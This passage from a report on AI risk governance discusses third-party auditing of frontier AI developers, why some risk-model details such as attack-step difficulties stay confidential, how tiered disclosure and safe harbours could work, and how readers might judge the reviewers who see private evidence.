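Some evidence will stay private under any reporting standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone isn't enough to justify trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine those details and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

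The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, roughly the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular AI system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

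Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might see an AI model's internals, training records, the company's use of computing power and records of its decisions, and might interview staff. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically if any of them failed, much like an assumption register with signposts.

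The levels would make it harder for a company to describe a light review as a thorough one. But they apply to audits of a company's safety practices, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure without testing whether the resulting estimate was any good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, which partly addresses this problem. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, that already assess AI systems. These contributors know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

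### Reasons to withhold

A detailed attack model can help attackers. SaferAI measures each step's share of an attack's difficulty by dividing the logarithm of the step's chance of success by the logarithm of the whole attack's chance. In the ransomware baseline, the whole attack succeeds 6.4 percent of the time. Running malicious code succeeds 50 percent of the time, so it accounts for log 0.5 / log 0.064, or 25 percent, of the difficulty. Collecting files succeeds 90 percent of the time and accounts for only 4 percent.

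From the same calculation, a defender can learn which step already stops the most attacks, and a criminal can learn where to look for help. SaferAI published such results for its human panel. Without AI, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network, but with the AI of late 2025 the reverse was true. Publishing this probably helps criminals little, since ransomware gangs already know where their attacks fail. Would-be biological attackers have much less experience, so a similar table could help them considerably. SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so it will have to decide how much of those models to publish.

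Removing one sensitive number often doesn't hide it. Suppose the fraud team withholds the chance that criminals move the money out but publishes everything else. A reader can recover it from the total:

$20 million / (200 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $500,000) = 0.25.

To protect the figure, the team would have to withhold the total as well, or merge the three steps into a single probability of 0.05. Merging lets outsiders re-run the calculation but hides how the steps combine, the source of the example's fivefold error.

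Companies can reasonably withhold training methods as trade secrets, but companies have also hidden evidence they didn't want people to see. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Someone outside the company should therefore check each claim of confidentiality, not just the conclusion that depends on it.

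Secrecy also affects the data that modelers start from, because companies that suffer cyber attacks often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could use privileged records like those Google's threat intelligence teams hold. This would probably improve the baselines, which now use poor data that anyone can examine, but few people could examine the new records.

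Legal liability gives people another reason to withhold information. If a developer or evaluator publishes a new type of attack before anyone has a defence against it, and criminals use it, victims may blame the developer or evaluator. A written warning could also become evidence that a company knew about a danger and released its AI model anyway.

### Tiered disclosure and safe harbours

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail according to their legal role and security clearance. The public would get the main findings, and trusted technical bodies would get the sensitive scenarios and parameters. For the fraud model, the tiers might look like this:

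| Reader | Material (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Equations, general attack steps, main assumptions, the total as a range, and a list of what is missing and why |
| Vetted reviewers | Every parameter, each expert's answers and the complete code |
| Regulators and security agencies | Unreported incidents, company logs and details of undefended attack routes |

Participants thought that a risk model's structure would often be more useful to share than its parameters, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Sharing the structure would have been enough to expose the AI 2027 growth curve, but not a shaky parameter such as SaferAI's guess about the share of gangs that both encrypt and steal data. For a biological attack, the list of steps may be the dangerous part. What each tier discloses therefore has to vary with the risk, and someone other than the modelers should approve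 it.

A safe harbour would protect people from some legal consequences when they disclose a risk in good faith. Jackson and colleagues recommend one so that developers have less reason to hide a danger they have found. Brundage and colleagues would extend it to safety researchers and to auditors who follow established best practices, but they warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. A sensible version would protect reporting a danger but not the conduct that caused it. Otherwise, a company could release a reckless product and escape responsibility by reporting it.

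The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a partial precedent. NASA runs it because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with their regulator. Workshop participants wanted a similar channel for AI, run by a body independent of both government and industry.

### Trusting people who have seen the evidence

Under restricted review, the public must trust the reviewers instead of the developer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a small, specialised body may work efficiently but struggle to win public trust, or even to get the information it needs. A broader body might seem more legitimate, but its members would have more trouble agreeing, and interested parties would have more chances to pressure them.

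Rules about independence can help. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both help a developer and later audit it. Under that rule, SaferAI, which has begun helping other organisations build their own risk models, would have to choose between those roles for each client. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random so that developers can't pick a friendly one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation.

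None of this lets an ordinary reader check a particular verdict. Reviewers can help readers judge it by publishing what they asked for, what the company refused, and whether their conclusion depends on redacted evidence, as METR did in part for Anthropic. They could also publish their results on seeded-error tests. If a review body reported catching 50 of 72 planted errors, including 10 of 24 omissions, readers could partly judge its reliability without seeing any sensitive parameters.
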